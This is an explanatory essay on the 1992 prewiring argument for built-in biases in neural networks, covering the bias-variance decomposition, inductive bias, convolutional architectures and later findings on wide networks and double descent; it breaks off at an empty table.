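# Why learning complex tasks from data may require built-in biases: the prewiring argument for neural network architectures

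## Learning a function from examples

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, and training tunes those numbers until the formula roughly reproduces a set of examples. The prewiring argument, made by Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (1992), is that no realistic set of examples can cover the range of possible inputs for hard tasks such as vision, so designers must "prewire" the important generalisations. This means building them into the network, or into the form in which it receives its data, before training starts.

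The argument contains a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim, which few people who study learning dispute, is that every learner needs some inductive bias, meaning a reason to prefer one rule to another when both fit the examples equally well. The strong claim is that designers have to supply the important generalisations of each hard task. This is still contested, partly because neural networks have since become very good at vision and language, some with a lot of built-in structure and some with little.

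Both claims rest on a small amount of statistics, in which the word "bias" has two different meanings.

### The best possible prediction

In supervised learning, a program receives a training set of examples, each pairing an input x with an output y, and has to produce a function f that gives good outputs for new inputs. The input might be a scanned digit, stored as the brightness values of its 256 pixels, and the output the digit's name. The usual assumption is that the training examples and the new cases come independently from the same unknown source.

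Squared error, (y − f(x))², is a common measure of how bad a prediction is. It cannot always reach zero, since the same input may come with different outputs. Two patients of the same age and weight rarely have the same blood pressure. The best a predictor can do is to give the average output for each input, and statisticians call this average, as a function of x, the regression function. Write it g(x). Györfi (2013), in *Nonparametric Statistics*, gives the short proof. For any f and any fixed x,

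E[(y − f(x))²] = E[(y − g(x))²] + (g(x) − f(x))²

where E means the average over the outputs that occur with that x. The cross term vanishes because y − g(x) averages to zero. Nothing the learner does can change E[(y − g(x))²], the noise. The other term is never negative and is zero only when f(x) = g(x). So learning, under squared error, amounts to estimating g from a finite set of noisy examples.

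Classification fits the same scheme. If y is 1 for pictures of cats and 0 for everything else, g(x) is the probability that picture x shows a cat.

### Bias, variance and noise

A different training set would have produced a different f. Write f(x; D) for the prediction at x after training on the set D, and f̄(x) for the average of that prediction over all the training sets of the same size that the source could have produced. The error on a new example then splits into three differences:

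y − f(x; D) = (y − g(x)) + (g(x) − f̄(x)) + (f̄(x) − f(x; D))

Squaring this gives three squares and three cross products. Every cross product averages to zero, because y − g(x) and f̄(x) − f(x; D) each have mean zero and are independent of one another, while g(x) − f̄(x) is a constant. What remains is

expected squared error = noise + (f̄(x) − g(x))² + E[(f(x; D) − f̄(x))²]

The gap f̄(x) − g(x) is the statistical bias, or how far off the learner is on average. The last term is the variance, or how much the prediction changes from one training set to another.

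The k-nearest-neighbours method illustrates both. To predict at x, it averages the outputs of the k training inputs closest to x. Suppose the target is g(x) = x², the noise has variance 0.04, and the training inputs lie 0.1 apart (…, −0.1, 0, 0.1, …). The prediction is for x = 0, where the correct value is 0.

With k = 1, the prediction is the output observed at 0. It is correct on average but has the full variance of a single observation. With k = 5, the method averages the outputs at 0, ±0.1 and ±0.2, whose true values are 0, 0.01, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.04. The mean of these values is 0.02, so the squared bias is 0.0004, and averaging five independent observations cuts the variance to a fifth. With k = 11, the neighbours extend to ±0.5 and the mean of the true values rises to 0.1.

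| k | Squared bias | Variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.0004 | 0.008 | 0.0084 |
| 11 | 0.01 | about 0.0036 | about 0.0136 |

The sum falls to its lowest point, about 0.0073, at k = 7 and then rises. Noise in the new example adds another 0.04 for every k. A simulation in Györfi's lecture notes shows the same pattern over a whole curve. With 200 noisy points, averaging within intervals of width 0.03 gave an error of 0.062. A width of 0.1 reduced the error to 0.0036, and a width of 0.5 raised it to 0.013.

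Heskes (2025) proved in *Bias-variance decompositions* that only one family of error measures allows a clean split into noise, bias and variance. The family includes squared error and cross-entropy, the usual training measure for classifiers. The count of wrong answers is not in the family, so anyone who refers to the bias and variance of a classifier's error rate is using a substitute definition.

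### Parametric and nonparametric learners

A parametric learner assumes the form of the target function in advance and uses the data only to estimate a fixed number of parameters. Fitting a straight line is the standard example. A few points are enough if the target is a line, but if it isn't, the learner can never do better than the best-fitting line, however much data it gets.

A nonparametric learner, such as nearest neighbours, assumes no fixed form and can approximate almost any function given enough data. The distinction between parametric and nonparametric learners is not sharp. As Geman and colleagues pointed out, a neural network of fixed size is strictly parametric, and becomes nonparametric only if its designers let it grow with the training set. A parametric learner can do better than a nonparametric one even when its assumed form is wrong. On a small training set, a straight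 line can predict a gently curved target better than nearest neighbours, because its low variance more than makes up for its bias.

Nonparametric learners have the advantage of consistency, the guarantee that the error goes to the minimum possible as the number of examples grows without limit. Stone (1977) constructed consistent estimators from nearest neighbours in *Consistent Nonparametric Regression*. The conditions given in *On the Strong Universal Consistency of Nearest Neighbor Regression Function Estimates* (1994) are mild: k must grow without limit while k/n, the share of the n training examples that go into each average, shrinks to zero. Increasing k removes the variance, and shrinking k/n keeps the neighbours close, which removes the bias. If the training inputs in the example above are 0.01 apart instead of 0.1, the best k rises from 7 to 43, those 43 neighbours all lie within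 0.21 of the target point, and the sum of squared bias and variance drops from 0.0073 to about 0.0012.

However, consistency does not guarantee how fast the error falls. Györfi notes that for any estimator, the error falls arbitrarily slowly on some distributions, and that guaranteeing a rate requires some restriction, such as assuming that the target is smooth. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996), in *Slow Rates of Convergence*, state the same for classification.

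*A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) has since established, for yes/no classification, how fast a learner's error can approach that of the best function in a given class when the constants may depend on the distribution. Only four rates are possible. For a finite class, the gap shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, n. For some infinite classes it can shrink almost exponentially, and for others faster than 1/√n. For all remaining classes, a learner can still close the gap given enough examples, but its progress can be arbitrarily slow. This last group includes any class that can label some infinite set of inputs in every possible way, such as the class of all functions.

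These results concern the worst distributions, and a target like x² is far easier to learn. But if a learner must handle every possible function, consistency puts no limit on how many examples it will need to reach a given accuracy.

### Two meanings of bias

Tom Mitchell brought the word into machine learning in 1980 with a sense of its own. Bias, for Mitchell, was "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from agreement with the training examples. This is now called inductive bias. (Everyday talk of biased AI usually means unequal treatment of groups of people, a sense that Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, separate from systematic error. Unfairness plays no part in either meaning here.)

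A small example shows why a learner needs some bias. Suppose each input consists of three yes/no answers, which makes eight possible inputs, and the training set gives the correct yes/no output for five of them. Eight different functions agree with all five examples, one for each way of filling in the remaining three outputs. For any of the three missing inputs, four of these functions output "yes" and four output "no". Unless something favours some of these functions over the others, the examples give no basis for predicting the missing outputs.

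Inductive bias is a property of the learner, whereas statistical bias is an error that depends on the learner, the task and the size of the training set. A strong inductive bias need not cause any statistical bias. For example, a learner that considers only functions of the form a·x² predicts 0 at x = 0 from every training set, so on the earlier task its prediction there has no bias and no variance. If the target were x² + 1, the same learner would be wrong by 1 at that point, however many examples it saw.

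In *Machine Learning Bias, Statistical Bias, and Statistical Variance of Decision Tree Algorithms*, Dietterich and Kong measured how machine learning bias turns into statistical bias. Their artificial test problem was to divide the points of a square into six classes. One learner was C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, which here split the square with horizontal and vertical cuts. The others were C4.5 with a rule that kept its trees small and a nearest-neighbour learner. They trained each learner on many different training sets. A test point counted towards statistical bias if more than half of the training sets led to a wrong answer there. Variance was the average number of errors minus the number of such points.

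| Learner | Average errors | Statistical bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5 | 2,834 | 1,788 | 1,046 |
| C4.5, at least 25 training examples per region | 4,476 | 4,281 | 195 |
| Nearest neighbour | 2,074 | 377 | 1,697 |

The true boundaries between the classes were slanted, so the small trees' strong preference for a few straight cuts was wrong for the problem, and nearly all of their errors were systematic. The nearest-neighbour learner assumes little more than that close points tend to share a class. This assumption was correct but weak, and most of the learner's errors came from which examples it happened to receive.

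The distinction matters for the prewiring argument because Geman and colleagues use "bias" in both senses. In their mathematics, bias is a term in the error that should be small, yet they advise designers to introduce bias on purpose. These uses are consistent only if the designer's inductive bias is right for the task, in which case it lowers variance and adds little or no statistical bias.

### Where neural networks carry their inductive bias

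Much of a network's inductive bias lies in its architecture, the pattern of connections among its units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the one before.

In a fully connected network, every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. Suppose the input is an image of 16 × 16 pixels and the next layer also has 256 units, one per pixel. That layer has 256 × 256 = 65,536 weights. The architecture doesn't encode which pixels are neighbours, so the network would learn just as well if the pixels of every image were shuffled in the same way.

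In a locally connected network, each unit receives input from only a small patch of the image, such as the 5 × 5 pixels around its own position. A layer of 256 units then has 25 weights per unit, or 6,400 in all. This builds in the assumption that nearby pixels are related.

A convolutional network goes further and uses the same 25 weights at every position, which is called weight sharing. The whole layer then has 25 weights, though real networks use many such sets in parallel. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes a convolutional network as a fully connected one with some weights removed and others forced to be equal. These constraints give it a hard inductive bias, meaning that it cannot represent some functions at all, whereas a soft bias only makes some functions less preferred.

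The transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, splits its input into pieces such as words or small image patches and represents each piece as a list of numbers. At every layer, an operation called attention recomputes each list as a weighted mixture of all the others, with weights that depend on the contents of the pieces. A transformer also shares weights, because it uses the same learned weights to compute the mixture at every position. But in its basic form, nothing favours nearby pieces over distant ones. Each piece's list includes information about its position, and the transformer has to learn any preference for neighbours during training.

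Inductive bias can come from sources other than architecture. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) lists several, including the optimisation algorithm, the order of the training examples, and penalties on large weights.

Discussions of what to build into a network often involve two properties, invariance and equivariance. A function is invariant to a transformation if its output stays the same when the input is transformed. For example, a cat detector should answer "cat" wherever the cat is in the picture. A function is equivariant if its output changes in the matching way. If the cat moves three pixels to the left, a program that outlines the cat should move the outline three pixels to the left.

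Weight sharing makes a convolutional layer equivariant to shifts, since the same 25 weights produce the same response wherever a pattern appears. Taking the largest response over all positions discards the location and makes the output invariant. A locally connected layer has neither property built in, because each position has its own weights. In practice, convolutional networks are only approximately equivariant. Wilson cites aliasing as a cause, the distortion that arises when a signal is sampled too coarsely. Many convolutional networks keep only every second position from one layer to the next, so a one-pixel shift has no exact counterpart in the coarser grid.

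## The argument of Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat in 1992

Weight sharing was already in use when Geman and colleagues wrote their paper. They cite the network that Yann Le Cun's group trained in 1989 to read handwritten zip codes, an early convolutional network, as one of several cases in which a constrained architecture had beaten a general-purpose one. Engineers had struggled for years to write down the rules a machine would need to see, follow speech or give expert advice. Many researchers hoped that a general-purpose network with a good learning algorithm could learn those rules from examples alone, and Geman and colleagues argued against this hope.

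Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat granted that a network could in theory learn complex tasks without built-in biases, because a network that grows at the right pace with its training set is consistent. They asked whether training sets for interesting problems could ever be large enough to make both bias and variance small. Faster computers do not affect the answer, because the limit is the number of examples.

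Their answer was closer to no than to yes. The argument runs through a long tutorial on statistics and comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. A learner that presupposes little about the target function has high variance on any finite training set.
2. When inputs have many dimensions, removing that variance with data alone takes more examples than anyone can collect.
3. Hard perceptual tasks are therefore problems of extrapolation: the learner must produce outputs for inputs that its training examples do not adequately represent. General-purpose learners then fall back on continuity or parsimony, which is usually not enough.
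4. Consistency does not help, because it concerns unlimited data.

Conclusion: designers have to "prewire the important generalizations". Finding the right ones is harder than learning, and more fundamental.

### Variance in two small experiments

The evidence that flexible learners have high variance comes from two classification tasks, one of which used artificial data. In that task, points fell at random in a rectangle 12 units wide and 3 high, and the learner had to classify each point as above or below a sine wave that completed three periods across the rectangle's width. Each training set contained 50 points of each kind. Because Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat knew the right answer everywhere, they could draw 100 training sets, train a learner on each, and compute squared bias and variance directly from the predictions.

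They also ran a noisier version in which each label belonged to a random point within one unit of the recorded point, so labels near the wave were unreliable. The networks had a single layer of hidden units between the input and the output.

| Learner | Best setting, reliable labels | Best setting, unreliable labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2 or 3 neighbours | 8 or 9 neighbours |
| Neural network | 15 hidden units | 1 hidden unit |

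A network with one hidden unit can only draw a straight boundary, so it cannot reproduce the wave. It still did best on the unreliable labels, because the predictions of larger networks varied so much from one training set to the next. With five hidden units, for example, the variance was about 0.13 and the squared bias only 0.05.

The other task used real handwriting. Isabelle Guyon of AT&T Bell Laboratories had collected 1,200 digits from 12 people, each of whom wrote every digit ten times. Each sample became a black-and-white 16 × 16 pixel image. The writers had copied a standard model of each digit, which made the set rather easy, so Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat flipped each pixel with probability 0.2. They kept 600 samples for testing and drew training sets of 200 from the other 600.

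The nearest-neighbour method measured the distance between two pictures by counting the pixels in which they differed. Bias rose and variance fell as the number of neighbours grew, just like in the sine wave task. For a neural network with four hidden units, the total error was lowest after about 100 passes through the training set, then rose even though the fit to the training examples kept improving. When Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat chose the best stopping time for each network size, the lowest mean squared error they could reach was about 2, which corresponds to roughly 40 percent of the digits misclassified.

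The measured variance is probably too low, because the training sets of 200 were drawn from the same 600 digits and any two share about a third of their examples on average. The measured bias includes any real ambiguity in the noisy pictures, because the true regression function for handwriting is unknown and Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat used the correct label in its place.

The variance of the networks also dipped among the largest ones tested, which had up to 24 hidden units, instead of rising steadily with size. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat attributed this to incomplete training and their use of early stopping, but later measurements on far larger networks make it seem less likely that the dip was an accident.

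### Why more data was no way out

To show the gap between theory and practice, Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat imagined a machine that reads every unambiguous handwritten character, in any style, drawn or etched with any tool on any material, at any size and angle, under any lighting. They assumed that people read all of these without error, so the best possible error is zero. Consistency guarantees that a growing network would approach zero error with enough training data. They judged that real training sets would always be far too small for this, and that a sufficiently large one "exists only in theory". They gave no calculation for this case.

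Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat found more general support for their argument in the proof that neural networks can be consistent, which shows where the need for data comes from. R(f) is the true average error of a function f, and T(f) is its average error on the training set. If f is fixed in advance, T(f) approaches R(f) as the training set grows, by the law of large numbers. But a learner chooses its function, f̂, for its low error on examples it has already seen, so T(f̂) is likely to be lower than R(f̂).

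To get round this, the proof requires T to lie within some small distance ε of R for every function in the learner's class at the same time. If f* is the best function in the class, then

R(f̂) ≤ T(f̂) + ε ≤ T(f*) + ε ≤ R(f*) + 2ε

The middle step holds because f̂ has the lowest training error of all the functions in the class. So f̂ is almost as good as the best of them.

The number of examples needed for learning depends on the richness of the class of functions being searched, which theorists measure by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension. A small class needs few examples, but its best function may be far from the target. A class rich enough to come close to any target needs a great many, and Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat described the sample sizes that theorists had derived for neural networks as "prohibitively large".

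These figures, however, are upper bounds. That many examples are always enough, but fewer might also be enough for a particular task. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat conceded that the bounds were worst cases and could be improved, but held that anyone who assumes essentially nothing about the target will need large samples. They are right about the worst targets, but this does not settle whether reading or seeing is anywhere near the worst, which depends on how many examples it takes to cover the inputs that occur in practice.

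Standard methods for tuning a learner did not remove the trade-off between bias and variance either. Cross-validation, for instance, leaves out each training example in turn, trains on the rest, and selects the number of neighbours or hidden units that gives the best predictions for the examples left out. This finds a good compromise for the available data, but the best compromise can still be far from the best possible predictor.

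### Sine waves beyond the data

A learner whose training set does not cover the inputs has to produce answers where it has no useful examples. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat called this extrapolation, and used the word for two different situations.

In one example, a learner trained inside the rectangle has to classify points far to the left or right of it. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat reasoned through this case but did not run it. With few examples and few neighbours, the nearest-neighbour boundary there depends on where the outermost training points happen to lie. With more of both, it settles around the horizontal axis, because the wave passes through height zero at both ends of the rectangle and the method extends the labels at the edge outwards. If the real wave continues, this boundary is wrong for every point between the axis and the wave, which is about 21 percent of a strip as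 high as the rectangle. More examples from inside the rectangle would make the boundary more stable without correcting this error.

The same problem can arise inside the rectangle, within the range of the training inputs. If the wave has three periods, 100 examples give about 33 per period, but if it has thirty, they give only about three. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat counted this as extrapolation too, because the examples are too sparse to reveal the pattern.

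Their remedy was to estimate the boundary with a Fourier series (a sum of sine and cosine waves) along the horizontal axis. This builds in a preference for periodic solutions, so the learner can combine examples from different periods, and its predictions repeat outside the rectangle. The method would be a poor choice for a boundary that does not repeat.

Continuity means treating nearby inputs alike, which does not help with some tasks even in principle. Doursat, Konen and colleagues (1993), in *Neural Mechanisms of Elastic Pattern Matching*, give the example of recognising which symmetry a pattern has. Two mirror-symmetric patterns can have hardly a pixel in common, so patterns with the same symmetry do not form clusters. In simulations, their system learned to classify three kinds of symmetry with 96 percent reliability from only one example of each, because they had built in the restriction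 that a symmetry preserves the local layout of a pattern.

Geman and colleagues saw no reason to expect that hidden layers would overcome these limits by discovering useful features of the input, as many researchers hoped. They regarded hidden units as another flexible way to approximate functions, much like the bell-shaped kernels of older statistical methods.

Much of the argument depends on the judgement that neural networks behave like nearest neighbours on small training sets. A network whose structure or training already favours the generalisations that matter need not do so, even if it can approximate any function given enough data. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat had little evidence for this judgement. On 200 digits, small networks with one hidden layer did about as well as nearest neighbours.

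### A better distance between digits

In their final experiment, Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat tested what a designed bias could do. They went back to the handwritten digits, this time without flipping any pixels, and ran nearest neighbours with two measures of distance.

The number of pixels that differ is a poor measure of whether two shapes are alike. If a vertical stroke 16 pixels tall and one pixel wide moves one pixel to the right, it differs from the original in 32 pixels, whereas a blank picture differs in only 16. Elastic matching instead treats each picture as a grid of linked black and white points, searches for the best way to lay one grid over the other while keeping neighbouring points together, and measures how much distortion this takes. By this measure, the shifted stroke is at distance zero from the original, and a stroke at a slightly different angle is close to it.

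Nearest neighbours had a clearly lower error with the elastic distance than with the pixel distance. The network, even with the best number of hidden units and the best stopping time, only matched nearest neighbours with the pixel distance. Both nearest-neighbour runs used the same learning rule and the same digits, so the gain came from the change in representation.

The experiment was small and used tidy handwriting. Its neural network was fully connected, so the results cannot show whether elastic matching would also have beaten a network with built-in structure, such as a convolutional one.

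Elastic matching contains no information about what digits look like, and it works for other shapes. Doursat and colleagues had tried it on office equipment, and they also used it to recognise faces from a set of 88 people, with only one stored front-facing picture of each. When the new picture showed a turned head or a different expression, the program's best match was the right person about 97 percent of the time. In the few failures, people had tilted their heads within the plane of the picture, a kind of variation that the designers had not built into the program. The group then extended the matching procedure to handle rotation and changes of size.

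### Problems that needed no prewiring

Geman and colleagues thought that some problems don't need built-in generalisations. One of their examples came from General Motors, which was trying out a new way of casting engine parts. Workers packed sand around a Styrofoam model of the part and poured in molten metal, which vaporised the foam and took its place. Too many castings failed, and engineers recorded 80 process variables for 470 castings. No single variable predicted success, but CART, a program that divides the input space into boxes and estimates the chance of success in each, found settings that cut the scrap rate by over 75 percent.

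The 470 examples could not cover a space of 80 dimensions, but the engineers needed only one achievable range of settings with a high chance of success, not the outcome of every combination. The statisticians also made important changes to the standard program to suit production conditions, adding some knowledge of the task by hand.

Lending was another exception. A lender has about 20 facts on each applicant, such as income and credit history, along with records of many thousands of past loans. The usual statistical model assumes a linear relationship, which may be wrong, and no good theory exists to replace it. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat thought a flexible learner suited this problem because there are so many records for so few variables.

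The loan example is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. Splitting each of 20 variables into just high and low gives more than a million combinations, so many thousands of records do not cover that space either. If a flexible learner does well on loans, it is probably because the chance of repayment varies in a simple way with an applicant's circumstances. The amount of data a task requires would then depend on how regular the task is as well as on the number of inputs, and Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat gave no measure of how regular vision is. They did acknowledge that for many problems one could argue that a more or less blank architecture performs acceptably with a realistic number of examples.

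### Brains and words heard once

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat argued that a learner can learn quickly if it gives up generality. This was their answer to the fact that people learn quickly and reliably, which seems to contradict their argument. Children, for example, often remember a new word after hearing it once or twice. On this view, brains are good at the tasks they face because they have suitable biases, acquired through the evolution of the species and the development of the individual. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat thought it far-fetched that artificial networks would have those biases merely because they are made of brain-like units.

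This reply makes fast learning compatible with the premises, but it is not evidence for them. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat did not identify the biases that brains have. They attributed these biases to both evolution and individual development, which left open how much of the bias is present before any experience.

Stuart Geman returned to the subject in *Compositionality*, a later essay for general readers. Geman writes that a child who is ready can learn a capital E from a single example and then find the letter in complex scenes, whatever its colour, size or style. Geman suggests that the regularity brains exploit is hierarchy. An E consists of four reusable line segments and is itself a reusable part of thousands of words. A child who already recognises line segments only has to learn how the four fit together, which takes few examples. Geman says it is speculation that whatever people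 can learn has this kind of structure, as the argument assumes.

In *Compositionality, MDL Priors, and Object Recognition*, Bienenstock, Geman and Potter (1996) tried to turn the idea into a working theory of vision. They proposed a model in which simple elements combine under grammar-like rules into objects with a tree structure. They had come to regard deformable templates, a close relative of elastic matching, as computationally intractable for unconstrained scenes.

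Geman also became more doubtful about invariance. In 1992, Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat had remarked that if a designer could prewire an invariant representation of objects, learning would only require storing a label for each object. They added that such a machine could not tell an upright object from an upside-down one, and so could not distinguish a 6 from a 9. Geman later wrote in *Invariance and selectivity in the ventral visual pathway* that recognition systems that are invariant to shape, pose, lighting and texture are never selective enough.

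### What is a prewired generalisation?

Other writers accepted the diagnosis and considered what to do about it. *Learning Internal Representations* (2019), a PhD thesis written in the 1990s and posted online much later, starts from the premise that learning is easier than identifying the right prior information and working out how to use it. The thesis credits almost all successful applications of neural networks to a good choice of architecture and data representation, which keeps the effective number of parameters small.

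Denise Reeves has restated the conclusion several times. In *Resolving the Geometric Locus Dilemma for Support Vector Learning Machines* (2015), Reeves wrote that the problem of prewiring "remains ill-defined" and asked how a designer identifies the important generalisations for a given problem, how the designer should wire them in, and what it means to introduce a carefully designed bias. In *Design of Data-Driven Mathematical Laws for Optimal Statistical Classification Systems* (2016), Reeves adopted the conclusion outright for learning any unknown function from data, and raised much the same questions.

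For problems in which a learner sorts inputs into two classes, Reeves herself proposes building in a representation of the classifier together with the boundary between the classes. Her 2016 paper develops learners with linear or quadratic boundaries, based on support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest possible margin. *Fundamental Laws of Binary Classification* (Reeves, 2022) describes a system of equations for such classifiers, meant to "statistically pre-wire" the important generalisations.

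This gives prewiring a definite meaning when the inputs in each class follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. The best boundary is then linear or quadratic, so building in that form adds no statistical bias. But this amounts to choosing a parametric learner for a problem whose form is known, and it gives little guidance on what to build in for recognising a tree in a photograph. Some of Reeves's wider claims also call for caution. She holds that Bayes' decision rule is mathematically inconsistent, but it can be proved easily that choosing the more probable class for each input minimises the expected number of errors.

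### The weak claim and the strong claim

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat did not separate the weak claim from the strong one, and their text supports both. They rely on the weak claim, that every learner needs some inductive bias, when they write that "truly model-free inference suffers from high variance" and when they advise that a designer can get round the bias/variance dilemma by giving up generality. Neither remark implies anything about how specific the bias has to be, so a preference for smooth functions would count.

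Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat make the strong claim that designers must supply the important generalisations of each hard task. They call it "essentially impossible" for a machine to learn complex tasks unless its designers first put well-chosen biases into its architecture. They make the claim most plainly when they write that "bias needs to be designed for each particular problem", and they suggest that in many cases "designing the right biases amounts to solving the problem".

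Other passages fall between the two claims. In their summary, Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat want categorisation to be largely built in, for example through "generic mechanisms for representation". Elastic matching is one such mechanism, and building it once for digits, faces and office equipment takes much less work than designing a new bias for each. They also allow that built-in properties may be "tuned later by experience", though not learned "in any statistically meaningful way". They do not explain where tuning ends and learning begins.

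If the four premises are true, they establish the weak claim. The strong claim depends on some further assumptions:

- General preferences, such as those for smooth or simple functions, are not enough for hard tasks. The authors illustrate this with the sine wave, which they chose because continuity fails on it.
- Neural networks have no useful preferences of their own beyond those of other flexible learners. The support for this is the tie between small networks and nearest neighbours on the digits.
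- Training sets will remain small compared with what hard tasks demand. The authors treat this as evident for perception, and base it on the size and variety of the input space.
- A learner cannot pick up the right bias from other tasks or from broad experience. The authors do not consider this possibility, although Geman's later example invites it: the child who learns an E at a glance already recognises line segments, and may have learned to do so by looking at other things.

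## Whether a flexible learner must pay in variance

The first premise of the prewiring argument is that a learner that assumes little about its target has high variance on any finite training set. Geman and colleagues applied this to neural networks by treating larger networks as ones that assume less. They expected bias to fall and variance to rise with the number of hidden units, and wrote that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance". Textbooks turned this into a general rule, which holds for nearest neighbours but fails for wide neural networks.

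### A sum is not a trade-off

Expected error is the sum of noise, squared bias and variance. The algebra allows bias and variance to fall together. A fall in one term would force a rise in another only if the total were fixed, and the total is what a designer is trying to lower. In a master's thesis, *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, Neal (2019) urged textbooks to make this clear. The thesis traces the idea of a trade-off to 1952, when Ulf Grenander described it in statistics as an "uncertainty principle".

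Averaging networks shows that adding weights can reduce variance without changing bias. Suppose a designer trains ten networks on the same examples, each from different random starting weights, and averages their outputs. Together they form one network with ten times as many weights. It has the same bias as a single network, because all ten have the same expected prediction, but the part of the variance that comes from the starting weights drops to a tenth.

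People believed in a general trade-off between bias and variance partly because some methods do have one. In nearest neighbours and smoothing splines, for example, changing a single parameter lowers bias and raises variance, or the reverse. They also relied on worst-case bounds from learning theory, which grow with the number of weights but cannot show that large networks actually have high variance.

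### Bias and variance in wide networks

The 1992 experiments already hinted that variance need not rise with network size. Variance dipped as the networks grew, which Geman and colleagues attributed to incomplete training. Neal points out that the dip extended beyond the very largest networks. The variance of the digit networks fell over roughly the last two thirds of the range of sizes, and in the sine wave task with reliable labels, variance was already falling between 7 and 15 hidden units.

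Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, repeated the measurement with much larger networks. They knew of no published measurements of both quantities in neural networks since 1992. Their networks were fully connected with one hidden layer, and they used five tasks:

- MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits
- a small version of MNIST with only 100 training examples
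- CIFAR-10, small colour photographs in ten classes
- SVHN, house numbers photographed from the street
- a noisy sine curve with 80 training points, for which the networks had between 5 and 10,000 hidden units

For each width, they drew 50 training sets by sampling the original with replacement, and trained a network on each. They did not penalize large weights or use other common guards against overfitting, and they usually kept training long after the network fitted every example. They made 500 passes through the data on full MNIST and 10,000 on the small version.

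Bias and variance both fell as the networks got wider on all five tasks. In the sine curve task, a hundred networks with 15 hidden units learned widely scattered curves, while a hundred networks with 10,000 units learned curves that were much more alike.

The measured variances are only estimates because the resampled training sets overlap, but the overlap was the same at every width and is unlikely to have produced the downward trend. On the 100-example task, Neal and colleagues found the downward trend only after tuning the step size (how far each update moves the weights) separately for each width. With one fixed step size, the variance followed a U-shaped curve. Adding layers, unlike adding width, raised the variance, but in the best-controlled version of the depth experiment this added only about 0.1 percent to the test error between 25 and 200 layers.

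Neal and colleagues then split the variance into two parts, which add up to the whole by the law of total variance. The first is the variance between networks trained on the same data from different random starts, averaged over training sets. The second comes from the sampled data, and is the variance between training sets in the predictions averaged over random starts. They estimated both from ten training sets with ten starts each.

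The variance due to random starts shrank with width once the networks were large enough to fit the data. The variance due to the data, which the 1992 argument is about, did rise with flexibility, but slowly, and then it levelled off.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, measured bias and variance across the range between small and very large networks. They trained ResNet34, a convolutional network with 34 layers, on separate halves of the CIFAR-10 training set, with widths from one eighth to four times the standard. As width increased, bias fell steadily, while variance rose and then fell. Variance followed the same pattern with other architectures and datasets.

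Bias was usually much larger than variance, so the total error fell as width increased. When variance was larger, the total rose and then fell. When bias dominated over one range of widths and variance over another, the total fell, rose and fell again.

### Double descent

Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this last pattern "double descent" in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018). It develops in four stages as a network grows:

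1. A very small network cannot represent the target. Its error is mostly bias, and falls as units are added.
2. A larger network starts to fit the noise in its examples. Variance rises faster than bias falls, and the error goes up.
3. At the interpolation threshold, the network has just enough capacity to fit every training example. Almost no freedom remains, so it has to bend to each wrong label, whatever this does to its predictions elsewhere. The error peaks here.
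4. Beyond the threshold, many different functions fit every example, and the training procedure settles on one of them. If it tends to settle on a smooth one, the error falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

*Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) summarises work by Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues, who found double descent in many tasks and architectures. It also appeared during a single training run, as the number of passes through the data grew, and became more pronounced with more wrong labels. With clean labels the peak in test error is often missing, and Yang and colleagues had to add wrong labels to the training set to produce it.

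The curve was known before it had its name. Wilson writes that Manfred Opper and colleagues had described it by 1989, three years before the paper by Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat.

### Minimum-norm regression

Linear regression shows why variance can fall as parameters are added. The learner predicts an output as a weighted sum of p features and estimates the weights from n examples. If p is less than n, ordinary least squares gives one best set of weights. If p is greater than n, infinitely many sets of weights fit the examples exactly, so the learner needs a rule for choosing one. The minimum-norm rule picks the set with the smallest sum of squares. Gradient descent, the standard way of training networks, reaches the same solution when all weights start at zero, as *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* (2021) explains.

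The case of a single training example is easy to work out. Its features form a list x of p numbers, and its output is y. The smallest weights that fit it are

w = y·x / |x|²

where |x|² is the sum of the squared features. If y contains an error ε, the prediction for a new input x′ is off by ε(x·x′)/|x|². Suppose the features are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. Then (x·x′)² averages |x|² over new inputs, so the variance of the prediction is σ²/|x|², where σ² is the variance of the noise.

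With one feature, |x|² is a single squared number that may be close to zero, so a small error in y can become a huge error in the prediction. This is the peak at the threshold, where the number of parameters equals the number of examples. With 1,000 features, |x|² is about 1,000 and the variance is about a thousandth of σ², because the learner spreads the error over so many weights that it hardly affects any one prediction.

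Spreading introduces bias. The learned weights all point in the direction of x, so the learner misses every part of the true weights at right angles to it. In general, n examples cover n of the p directions, and the bias is the share of the target that the learner misses, on average 1 − n/p.

For normally distributed features, the variance is σ²p/(n − p − 1) when p is below n − 1, and σ²n/(p − n − 1) when p is above n + 1. The table gives the values for 100 examples and noise variance 1. The squared true weights sum to 5 in every row, so a learner that always predicts zero would score 5.

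| Features | Squared bias | Variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
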